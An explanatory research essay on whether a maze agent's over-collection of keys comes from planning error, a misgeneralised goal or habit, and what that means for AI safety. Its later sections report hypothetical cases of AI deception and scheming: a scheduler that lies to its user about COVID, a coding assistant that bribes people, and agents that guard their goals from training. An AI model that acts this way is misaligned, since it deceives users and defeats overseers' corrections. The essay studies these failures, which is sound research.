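For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. The keys agent's goal might therefore be to get chests, get keys, or stand in a corner, since some planner would make it collect keys under each of these goals.

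Three compatible pairs exist for every policy and are very simple:

- The agent has no goal, and its planner always returns π. This is the habit view.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each move that π makes and 0 for any other, and its planner takes whichever move pays most at once. It collects spare keys because it wants to make exactly those moves.
- The agent gets −1 for each move that π makes and 0 for any other, and its planner takes whichever move pays least. It hates everything it does and does it reliably.

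These explanations seem silly, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Running the planner on the reward function gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three pairs above, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its length. An agent that wants chests open and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one that wants them closed and plans fairly well to get the opposite of what it wants.

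Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human must be more complex than the silly ones, because it has to describe many biases in detail. This part of their argument is weaker for a small network in a maze. "It wants chests and counts every key as worth one" and "it wants keys" are both short descriptions, so simplicity helps little in choosing between them.

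The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls explanations of this kind "prediction-identical". Because they predict the same behaviour, no observation can make one more probable relative to the other. Either would do for forecasting what the same agent will do next, but we want to know what would happen if it planned better, and the explanations differ on that.

An observer cannot choose between the readings from behaviour alone and needs an assumption about the planner or the goal. If the agent is a program, the observer can also inspect how it works. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that his cards are stronger. Her algorithm would show whether she had used her cards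 or Bob's manner to decide, provided that we knew what its variables stood for. In a neural network, working out what the variables stand for is a large part of the inspection.

### Changing the planner while the goal stays fixed

An experimenter can also change how well the agent plans. If the same goal has to explain what the agent does at lookahead depths of 2, 5 and 10, fewer goals will fit.

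In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem, in which several experts share one reward function but discount the future at different rates, so some plan further ahead than others. Earlier work had shown that, for a standard model of slightly random experts, two different discount factors can be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, if the observer knows both. Yao and colleagues show that an observer who assumes the wrong factors may find no reward function that fits, or exactly one, which can be wrong. In their tests with more than two experts, however, only a small set of discount factors allowed any fit. This is a reason to test an agent at many depths instead of two.

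Their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because it assumes that each expert plans well for its own horizon. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the keys agent, because a discount factor is not the same as a lookahead depth.

The test requires the agent to have the same goal at every planning depth, so the experimenter has to freeze whatever scores the plans. Suppose an agent takes four keys at depth 2 and one at depth 10. If its goal could change with depth, it might have wanted keys at depth 2 and chests at depth 10, and each policy could again be explained separately in an unlimited number of ways.

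### Comparing the agent with hand-written ones

Barnett proposed two hand-written agents for comparison, a key collector and a chest opener. Both plan perfectly, so the comparison has no category for an agent that pursues chests but plans badly. In the one-chest corridor, a planner that pursued chests with a lookahead of 4 took all three spare keys first. The perfect key collector would do the same, so the comparison would misclassify this planner as a key collector.

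*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of error in a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens one door. In one example, the agent wants the red gem. It uses a key on the first door in its way without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second door.

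At the first door, the prediction of a standard model, which assumes perfect planning with occasional random slips, shifted from the red gem to the yellow one because the agent could still reach the yellow gem without a key. Human observers correctly inferred that the agent wanted the red gem, as did a model that assumes the agent plans a limited number of steps, acts, and then plans again. Across 16 examples, this second model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's.

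An experimenter could repair Barnett's comparison in the same way, by hand-writing an agent for each goal at each lookahead depth, with both accurate and inflated estimates of what a key is worth. The comparison would still cover only the mistakes the experimenter had thought of. Alanqary and colleagues' model did slightly worse than simpler models on examples where the agent had only taken a few false steps.

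### The agents-and-devices score

The comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues use to define goal-directed behaviour gives a score for any path τ:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)),

where p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d). The first sum covers possible reward functions R and the second covers possible devices d. The weight η is how probable each one seems before anyone has seen the path.

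The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper's devices choose each move based on the type of square ahead and the previous move. Its agents make the best move for their goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise make one of the other moves at random. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

Comparing how probable a movement is under each explanation works well for telling purposeful from aimless movement. Orseau and colleagues tested this on paths through a small grid with coloured balloons as possible goals, scoring each explanation by its negative log-probability (lower is better). A path that ran in circles scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away scored 83.5 as a device and 72.0 as an agent, so the test can still identify an agent that moves inefficiently.

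But the method allows only for random slips, and a planner with a short lookahead makes systematic mistakes. We can apply the score to the depth-4 planner in the one-chest corridor. This planner pursues chests but starts by moving left three times to collect spare keys. We assume here and below that planners break ties in favour of picking up keys sooner. The planner has four moves available at each step, though walls block two of them.

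- If the goal is keys, all three moves are the best ones, and the path has probability ∫(1 − ε)³ dε = 1/4.
- If the goal is chests, all three moves are slips, each to one of three wrong moves. The probability is ∫(ε/3)³ dε = 1/108.
- If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, p_agt is the average of these, about 0.130.
- A device that starts out facing left meets the same situation three times, with a key straight ahead after a move to the left. Averaged over all possible devices, the path has probability p_dev = 1/20.

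The score is therefore 0.130 / (0.130 + 0.050) = 0.72 in favour of an agent, which is correct. But the same calculation makes keys 27 times as probable a goal as chests, although the planner pursues only chests. If we add a third explanation, in which the agent pursues chests with a lookahead of 4 and an estimate of 0.5 per key, it also gives the path a probability of 1/4, so the evidence no longer favours keys over chests.

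The score also works poorly for agents that change targets. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent, but allowing agents to switch goals lowered the agent score to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, and each possible goal in their gridworld was a single square. An agent in the keys-and-chests game keeps moving from one target to the next, so the list of possible goals would have to include rewards for all keys, for all chests, and for mixtures of the two.

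### Why a small gain in planning cannot decide

The corridor used earlier for an agent that pursues keys had one key two steps to the left and three more beginning three steps to the right. This time, the agent in the corridor is a planner that pursues only chests but adds 0.5 for each key it would hold at the end of its search. No chest is within reach, the discount is again 0.9 per step, and the experimenter watches five steps of a longer episode.

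| Lookahead depth | Value of going left | Value of going right | Keys taken by the planner that pursues chests | Keys taken by the planner that pursues keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 3 | 3 |

The two planners take the same number of keys at every depth. A planner that places no value on keys themselves collects three times as many useless keys at depth 5 as at depth 2. An experimenter who stopped at depth 5 would probably conclude, wrongly, that it valued keys for their own sake.

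Searching five steps ahead could not have corrected the mistake. Deeper search corrects it only when the search reaches something that shows the keys are useless. That could be a chest the agent could open instead, as happened at depth 7 in the one-chest corridor, or the time limit, when unused keys earn nothing. Until then, under both readings, a better planner should gather keys better.

### Other sources of misleading results

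In the test, collecting spare keys has to reduce the agent's reward. With no discount and no time limit, an agent could collect every key, then open every chest, and still earn the maximum reward, so even a perfect planner that pursued chests might do this. The 2022 experiment came close to this situation because its discount factor was 0.999.

The agent's attempts to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display are a perception problem, so an experimenter should not count them as over-collection. It would be simpler to prevent these attempts by giving the network its key count in a form that doesn't look like the keys in the maze.

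Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that some of their test levels were impossible to complete. An agent that cannot reach the last chest loses nothing by gathering keys, so the experimenter should first use an exhaustive search program to discard such levels.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment needs explicit planners with known goals, to show how an agent behaves under each reading, and a trained network whose goal is unknown.

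Some explicit planners would pursue chests but overestimate each key's value, some would pursue only keys, and others would pursue a mixture of the two. Each would play at lookahead depths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, where 128 is the time limit in the 2025 rebuild. A 13-by-13 maze has at most 169 squares, and each of the ten keys and three chests is either present or gone, so there are at most 169 × 2¹³ situations, or about 1.4 million. A computer can work backwards through all of them without sampling, so a deeper search cannot fail because it overlooked a good plan.

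The network should be recurrent, so that after training it can run for more steps before each move without any change to its weights. It would train on levels with three keys and ten chests and earn reward only for chests. A planner that learned to predict the reward for each step would be a poor choice, because picking up a key never brings reward in training. The planner would learn to predict none, and the terminal-goal reading would be false almost from the start. The experimenter would train many networks with different random seeds, select those that over-collect keys, and give them 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 extra steps per move. If the extra steps do not improve play on levels where planning matters for other reasons, such as those with long dead ends, the result on spare keys means little.

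In each level with surplus keys, the experimenter would record:

- when the agent picks up each key and opens each chest
- how many steps it spends on detours for keys it cannot use
- whether it goes on to the remaining chests after taking the last key.

The largest penalty an agent will accept for taking a key is more informative than the number of keys it collects. Suppose a level continues after all the chests are gone, and one key lies next to the agent. The experimenter subtracts a penalty c, in units of one chest's reward, from the score of any plan that picks up the key. A planner that values a key at w for its own sake will accept a penalty of up to w, however far ahead it looks. A planner that pursues chests but adds an outdated estimate v per key at the end of its search will accept up to γ^(H−1) × v, where γ is the discount factor and H is the lookahead depth. With v = 0.5 and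 γ = 0.9, the largest penalty it will accept is 0.45 at depth 2, 0.33 at depth 5, 0.19 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 20.

The key must disappear if the agent does not take it at once. Otherwise, a planner that counts keys only at the end of its search would do best by planning to take the key later. If it made a new plan after every step, it might put off taking the key forever, and the experimenter would mistake this for a lack of interest in keys.

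A discount factor of about 0.95 would be a reasonable compromise for both training and testing. At 0.999, the highest price would still be 0.49 at depth 20, so the two planners would be hard to tell apart until the search reached the time limit. At 0.9, a chest forty steps away would be worth only 1.5 per cent of its reward, which may be too little for a network to learn from.

An experimenter cannot subtract a penalty from plans inside a network, but can place a key where fetching it delays reaching a chest. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a ten-step detour reduces the value of a waiting chest by 40 per cent. Varying the length of the detour would show how far the network will go for a key it cannot use, and whether that distance shrinks when the network has more time to compute.

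| What happens as planning improves | Planning error | Keys as a terminal goal | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare keys taken before the last useful chest | May rise at first, then fall towards zero | Rise or level off if keys are close together | No change |
| Highest price or longest detour accepted for a spare key | Falls | Stays about the same | No change |
| Keys taken when no chests are left | Fall if keys have a price, or when the search reaches the time limit | Continue, by better routes | Continue, by the same routes |
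| Last chest, if opening it ends the episode | Opened sooner | Put off while keys remain | Opened when the agent happens to approach it |

The amount of reward an agent gives up for a useless key would also show how much a mixed goal values keys. If an explicit planner still gives up 0.1 reward for a useless key when it plans all the way to the time limit, then it values a key about a tenth as much as a chest. This measure could also identify an agent that plans its route to the next key without considering whether it needs one, because such an agent would not weigh the length of a detour against the key's value.

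### A similar test in animals

Psychologists have long used a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts to get a result or from habit. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then gave them the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so they came to dislike the reward. When the animals could press the lever again, with no reward available, those that had received only moderate training pressed less. They had apparently been pressing to get the reward, since nothing else about the lever had changed.

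The same procedure works for mazes. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers treat a rat's route as habitual if the rat still runs it after the food at the end has lost its value.

The equivalent for the keys agent would be to devalue chests. The experimenter could briefly train the network on levels where it already holds keys, has none to pick up, and is penalized for opening chests, then freeze the weights again and put it in a maze full of keys. If it collects keys only for the sake of chests, it should stop collecting them. Freezing the weights serves the same purpose as withholding the reward from the animals, since it keeps the agent from learning during the test that keys no longer lead to anything good. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* gives the same reason for testing people without feedback.

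If the agent kept collecting keys after chests lost their value, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent could be acting out of habit, or it could have keys as a terminal goal. It could also be a planner that pursues chests but still uses its old estimate of what keys are worth and doesn't look far enough ahead. The devaluation test would therefore have to be combined with the tests at different planning strengths.

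The animal evidence also suggests that persistence does not prove a strong habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats did not respond to devaluation after 2 or 8 training sessions, but did after 16. They also did not respond after 31 sessions, as the usual theory predicts. An experimenter should therefore test the keys agent at several stages of its training.

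Devaluation can fail without researchers noticing. In some earlier studies, people ate a food until they were full, and most then kept pressing a key to earn more of it. The researchers concluded that these people had formed habits after a single day of training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many participants still wanted the food, so they repeated the experiment with money, making the devalued outcome a loss. Most of the 107 participants they analysed behaved as if pursuing a goal, and habit-like responses were more common among those who had misunderstood the change. They also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and again found more habit-like behaviour where devaluation had worked less well.

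A network might likewise keep collecting keys because the brief retraining did not change how it treats chests. The experimenter can check this by giving each network a key and putting it in a maze where chests are the only objects. If a network still opens them, its continued key collecting is not evidence about its goal.

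## What the answer changes for safety

A few wasted steps in a maze do no harm. The keys agent matters to safety researchers because the same fault could appear in systems that plan far better and act in the real world. The case for finding out its cause has four steps:

1. AI systems will get better at planning.
2. If an agent over-pursues a means because it plans badly, better planning will shrink the fault.
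3. If it does so because the means has become its goal, better planning will increase the harm.
4. Mistaking a wrong goal for a planning error is therefore costlier than the reverse.

Langosco and colleagues come close to stating the third step when they write that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal "can leverage its capabilities to visit arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incapable agent risks only accidents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that a technique could make outcomes worse if it helps an agent's skills, but not its goal, carry over to new settings.

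### The scheduler that knows what Alice prefers

Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant that arranges Alice's social life. It learned the job before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice usually met friends at restaurants. Its designers wanted it to arrange meetings wherever Alice preferred, but it came to pursue restaurant bookings.

The assistant knows that Alice prefers video calls during the pandemic, but it still tries to book restaurants. In an invented dialogue, Alice asks for a call, and the assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at a Thai restaurant. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

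A restaurant booking is like a key because it was useful only as a means, in this case for Alice to see her friends. A scheduler with the right goal but outdated information about Alice would also suggest a restaurant at first, but it would stop once she asked for a call. Alice has already asked Shah and colleagues' scheduler for a call and it still pushes for a restaurant, so more skill would only help it persuade her to go.

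The example is hypothetical, so it shows what the third step means without showing that it is true.

### Will the same agent get a better planner?

Developers keep making AI systems better at planning, but often by training a new system rather than adding search to an old one. The new system may have a different goal, but the argument still applies if its training has the same gap. A more capable agent trained only on levels with few keys would have no more reason than its predecessor to learn what spare keys are worth.

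Rising capability could also help developers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that more capable systems should be better at finding the rare training situations in which another agent goes wrong.

### A planning error can do lasting harm

Better planning may correct an error too late. In the tree-chopping game described earlier, Shah and colleagues' agent cut down nearly all the trees before it learned restraint. In some runs, they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the agent drove the trees extinct. Nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back. Even if this was a planning error, as one commenter on the game suggested, the harm was permanent.

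Better planning may also make the fault worse before correcting it. In one of the corridor examples, a planner that pursued only chests took one useless key when it looked two steps ahead and three when it looked five ahead. A developer who improves planning gradually could see behaviour worsen for a long time, even though the cause is harmless. The second step of the argument therefore holds only for improvements large enough to let the agent foresee the consequences it has been missing.

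### Does a wrong goal do more harm as skill rises?

The keys-and-chests game can't settle this, because the agent can do no harm in it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish performance that merely falls short of the best from detrimental performance, which falls below the baseline value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. To judge whether performance is catastrophic, they compare it with a second, usually much lower value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline, whereas a catastrophic agent undoes much of what people have built up.

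An agent that collects every key but never opens a chest earns zero reward, the same as if there were no agent in the maze. By this definition, over-collecting keys is suboptimal but never detrimental, however well the agent plans.

Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments does allow an agent to do worse than it would by doing nothing. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner often showed it the right order. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner competently and kept losing reward, even though its observations included the reward it had just received. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's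 view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost far less reward.

A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. The experiment didn't vary how well the agent planned, so it doesn't show that harm rises steadily with skill.

The supply of keys also limits the waste in a maze. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a case without that limit, in which a cleaning robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. In training, this keeps the floors clean. Once the robot finds a way to scatter the dust again, it can sweep the same floor forever. A more inventive agent is more likely to find such a trick, so the third step is most convincing where an agent can make more of the means or use the same one repeatedly. The three-state problem discussed earlier,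 in which a small weight on the means could lead to the worst possible result, also depended on this condition.

### Good behaviour that depends on poor planning

Better planning can also worsen behaviour that looked fine. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent suboptimality aligned if it has the wrong goal but behaves well because of a flaw in its reasoning. They imagine a robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists after cleaning.

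They consider another case more realistic, in which an agent might have a simple way to reach its goal that also suits its designers, and a complicated way that doesn't. It behaves well until it discovers the complicated way. Shah and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant whose goal is to have people accept its code. At first, the best way to do that is to write good code. Later it works out that it could steal money and bribe people to accept anything.

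This is the reverse of the planning-error reading, and Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that have the right goal but make mistakes. A small maze example shows the effect. An agent that pursues only keys has one key and stands in a corridor. A chest is one step to its right, and opening it ends the episode. Three spare keys lie three, four and five steps to its left. When no key is within its lookahead, the agent moves left or right at random.

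| Lookahead depth | Chance that it opens the chest before taking a spare key |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 or more | 0 |

At depth 1, the agent has to wander two steps to the left before it detects a key, and it usually reaches the chest first. At depth 3, it detects the nearest key immediately and goes straight to it. A developer who tested only the weakest planner might conclude that the agent was fairly good at opening chests.

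An agent that doesn't over-collect could therefore still have the wrong goal. This strengthens the fourth step of the argument, because a developer who improves the planner may create a problem that earlier tests could not have found.

### Would an agent protect its goal?

A wrong goal might also be harder to correct in a more capable agent. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an agent whose goal extends beyond the current round of training has a reason to avoid changes to that goal. It might then behave as its trainers want so that training doesn't change it.

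Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* breaks this argument into conditions. The agent must understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the episode. It must expect its goal to do better if future agents share it. Good behaviour in training must preserve the goal well enough, and the agent must expect to have enough power later to make waiting worthwhile.

Carlsmith doubts the strongest version, in which an agent's goal stops changing once it starts cooperating with training. Suppose an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. If a machine adjusted the altruist's brain the whole time to reward good stacking, the altruist might well come out loving bricks. Goals, habits and skills may overlap too much for training to improve the skills without changing the goal.

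Carlsmith reports a different objection from Katja Grace. If an agent behaves well only to protect its wish for paperclips, an agent that wished for staples would behave just as well. Nothing in training would stop the goal from drifting from paperclips to staples. An agent that foresaw this might see no point in behaving well to protect its goal. Carlsmith also notes that plotting takes effort, so training may favour agents that simply do the task.

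None of these objections rules out a weaker version, in which the goal changes somewhat but enough of it remains for the plan to make sense. Carlsmith leaves open how large the changes would be.

The keys agent meets none of the conditions. It has no memory, and nothing suggests that it knows about its training. A more capable agent that pursues chests would benefit from learning what spare keys are worth, while one that pursues keys would lose by any change that made it value them less. Even the agent that pursues chests might resist if it didn't recognize the change as a correction, since by its outdated estimate, passing up a key means losing a chest. Because either agent might resist, there is reason to correct either fault early, while the agent is too limited to interfere.

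### Which remedies depend on the cause?

| Remedy | If the cause is a planning error | If keys are a terminal goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search with the agent's own goal | Helps once the search reaches far enough | Makes key collecting more efficient |
| Rejecting targets the agent can't reach | Stops trips to the pictures of keys | Stops trips to the pictures of keys |
| Training on levels with spare keys | Can correct the estimate | Can reduce the weight on keys |
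| Asking a person in unfamiliar situations | Limits the harm without removing the cause | Limits the harm without removing the cause |

Improving the planner generally helps under only one reading, but the second row is a partial exception. Zhao argues that better judgements about which targets are reachable reduce both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, because the planner favours fewer bad targets. This wouldn't stop ordinary over-collection, though, because a spare key is easy to reach.

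When a developer doesn't know the cause, the most promising remedy is training on levels with spare keys, because unnecessary detours there lose reward whatever causes them.

### Training on levels that expose the fault

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did the most detailed study of this remedy for keys and chests. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random in fixed proportions, failed when fewer than about 10 per cent of the levels had ten keys and three chests rather than three keys and ten chests.

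Training can provably fail to remove a wrong goal when only a small share of the training levels expose it. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that expose the wrong goal is no larger than ε, some policy that meets this standard still pursues the wrong goal as well as it can after deployment.

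Suppose an agent wastes so much time on keys that it opens only two of the three chests in each level that has spare keys. It loses a third of the reward in those levels. If they make up 1 per cent of training levels, its average reward falls by only about 0.3 per cent, which imperfect training might never correct. If they make up 10 per cent, the loss is about 3.3 per cent.

The necessary share varies with the task, so no fixed percentage will be safe for every problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents needed only about 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese and a dish were sometimes in different places. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins.

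#### Looking for the agent's worst shortfalls

Instead of drawing levels at random, a trainer can look for those on which the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V(π; θ) is the return of the agent's policy π on that level, and the maximum is the return of the best possible policy. The goal of minimax regret training is to find the policy whose largest regret across all levels is as small as possible.

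Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method prevents the failure when it works as intended. Because the agent sees the whole level, one policy could in principle act perfectly, with zero regret, on every level. A policy within ε of that ideal is within ε of the best return on each level. It will therefore also do well after deployment, whatever the mix of levels, as long as they all belong to the set the trainer searched.

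The proof holds regardless of why an agent falls short. An outdated estimate, a goal of collecting keys and a habit all produce regret if they make the agent miss chests or lose time. This also means the method cannot be used to diagnose the fault, because its success would not show which one the agent had.

The two methods tested only approximate the ideal. One keeps a pool of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also edits those levels, for example by moving a wall or a key. Both usually increased the share of revealing levels and prevented the failure in cases where ordinary training did not. On keys and chests, a run took about 110 minutes on one processor, compared with 60 for ordinary training.

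Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible return, so ACCEL worked well when the exhaustive program supplied that figure but did worse than ordinary training when it relied on the agent's own best score instead.

Estimating regret from an agent's own best score is a poor way to find mistakes that the agent always makes. Suppose an agent has never opened more than one chest in a level where it could open three. Its best score and its usual score are both about 1, so its estimated regret is near zero, although its true regret is about 2. In a level with few keys, the same agent might have opened three chests once and average 2.5, which gives an estimated regret of 0.5. The method would keep the level with few keys and drop the one that exposes the fault.

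Training on the levels where the agent scores lowest is no substitute. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the method filled its pool with levels on which the agent earned nothing, and the agent failed to learn even the ordinary levels. In one of the cheese mazes, for most training mixtures, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the levels in the pool.

#### What this training does not guarantee

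The main experiments never let an edit turn a level with few keys into one with many. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could fill its pool with spare-key levels even if the original training levels had none. For keys and chests, each such edit randomly made one or the other scarce. The designers already knew that the ratio of keys to chests mattered. According to Shah and colleagues, the central difficulty with varied training is that a developer has to anticipate which of the many things that stayed constant in training might change later; few developers of a social scheduler, for example, would have thought of a pandemic.

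The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Supplying one is easy when the program can count opened chests, but much harder when people have to judge an unfamiliar situation.

Retraining may also leave traces of an old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained copies of these agents to reach other objects. In total, they tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object in each pair the agent reached first. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new feature.

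This is a reason for caution about correcting a keys agent late in training, but the comparison is imperfect. In these runs, the second stage contained only the new goal, so an agent lost no reward by keeping its preference for the old one. A keys agent retrained on levels with spare keys would lose reward each time it made a detour to collect one.

The training used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues corrected the behaviour, but their results do not show what caused it, because the high key counts fit both readings.

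### What a developer should do before the cause is known

A developer can often choose a remedy without knowing whether the agent has the wrong goal or plans badly. Let p be the probability that the agent has the wrong goal, h the harm from giving such an agent a better planner, and c the cost of training it on revealing levels first. If that training would prevent the harm, it is worth doing when p × h is greater than c. If h is fifty times c, for example, the training is worth doing when p is above 2 per cent. The training can also correct a planning error, which offsets some of its cost.

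By the same sum, the distinction matters less in a maze, where h is tiny and it would be reasonable to try a deeper search and see what happens. If a system can spend money or persuade people, the developer should assume its goal is wrong until there is good evidence otherwise.

Before retraining the agent, the developer should save a copy of it, because retraining may remove the over-collection and with it the chance to learn what caused it. The developer can then run the saved copy through the tests with prices, detours and different planning depths in a setting where it can do no damage. The developer should also test the retrained agent on kinds of surplus that its training left out, such as keys that remain after the last chest is open. If it over-collects there, the training has taught it about particular levels without removing the fault.

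It also helps to compare the agent with the strongest available planner. An exhaustive search program, or a separate agent trained to do as well as possible on a single level, can show how much reward the agent is missing. This uses better planning to find the fault without improving the planning of an agent whose goal is in doubt.

Reading the policy directly may reveal a problem before any test does. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that a person can follow. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The rules showed that the agent had learned to solve only that layout, not the general task, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Getting stuck looks more like a capability failure than the pursuit of a wrong goal,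 but reading the rules would still have warned the developer. A developer could not read a large neural network as easily.

Training can't cover everything, so Shah and colleagues also recommend monitoring a system after deployment. They suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. If the system needs unanimous agreement, it could interrupt people too often. It could also miss the fault, because models trained only on levels with few keys might all pursue the fourth key.

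If the saved agent gives up less for a useless key as its planning improves, the developer has good reason to treat the fault as a planning error and strengthen the planner. The developer would still be wise to stay within the planning depths tested, because an agent that behaves well at one depth may find a worse plan at the next.
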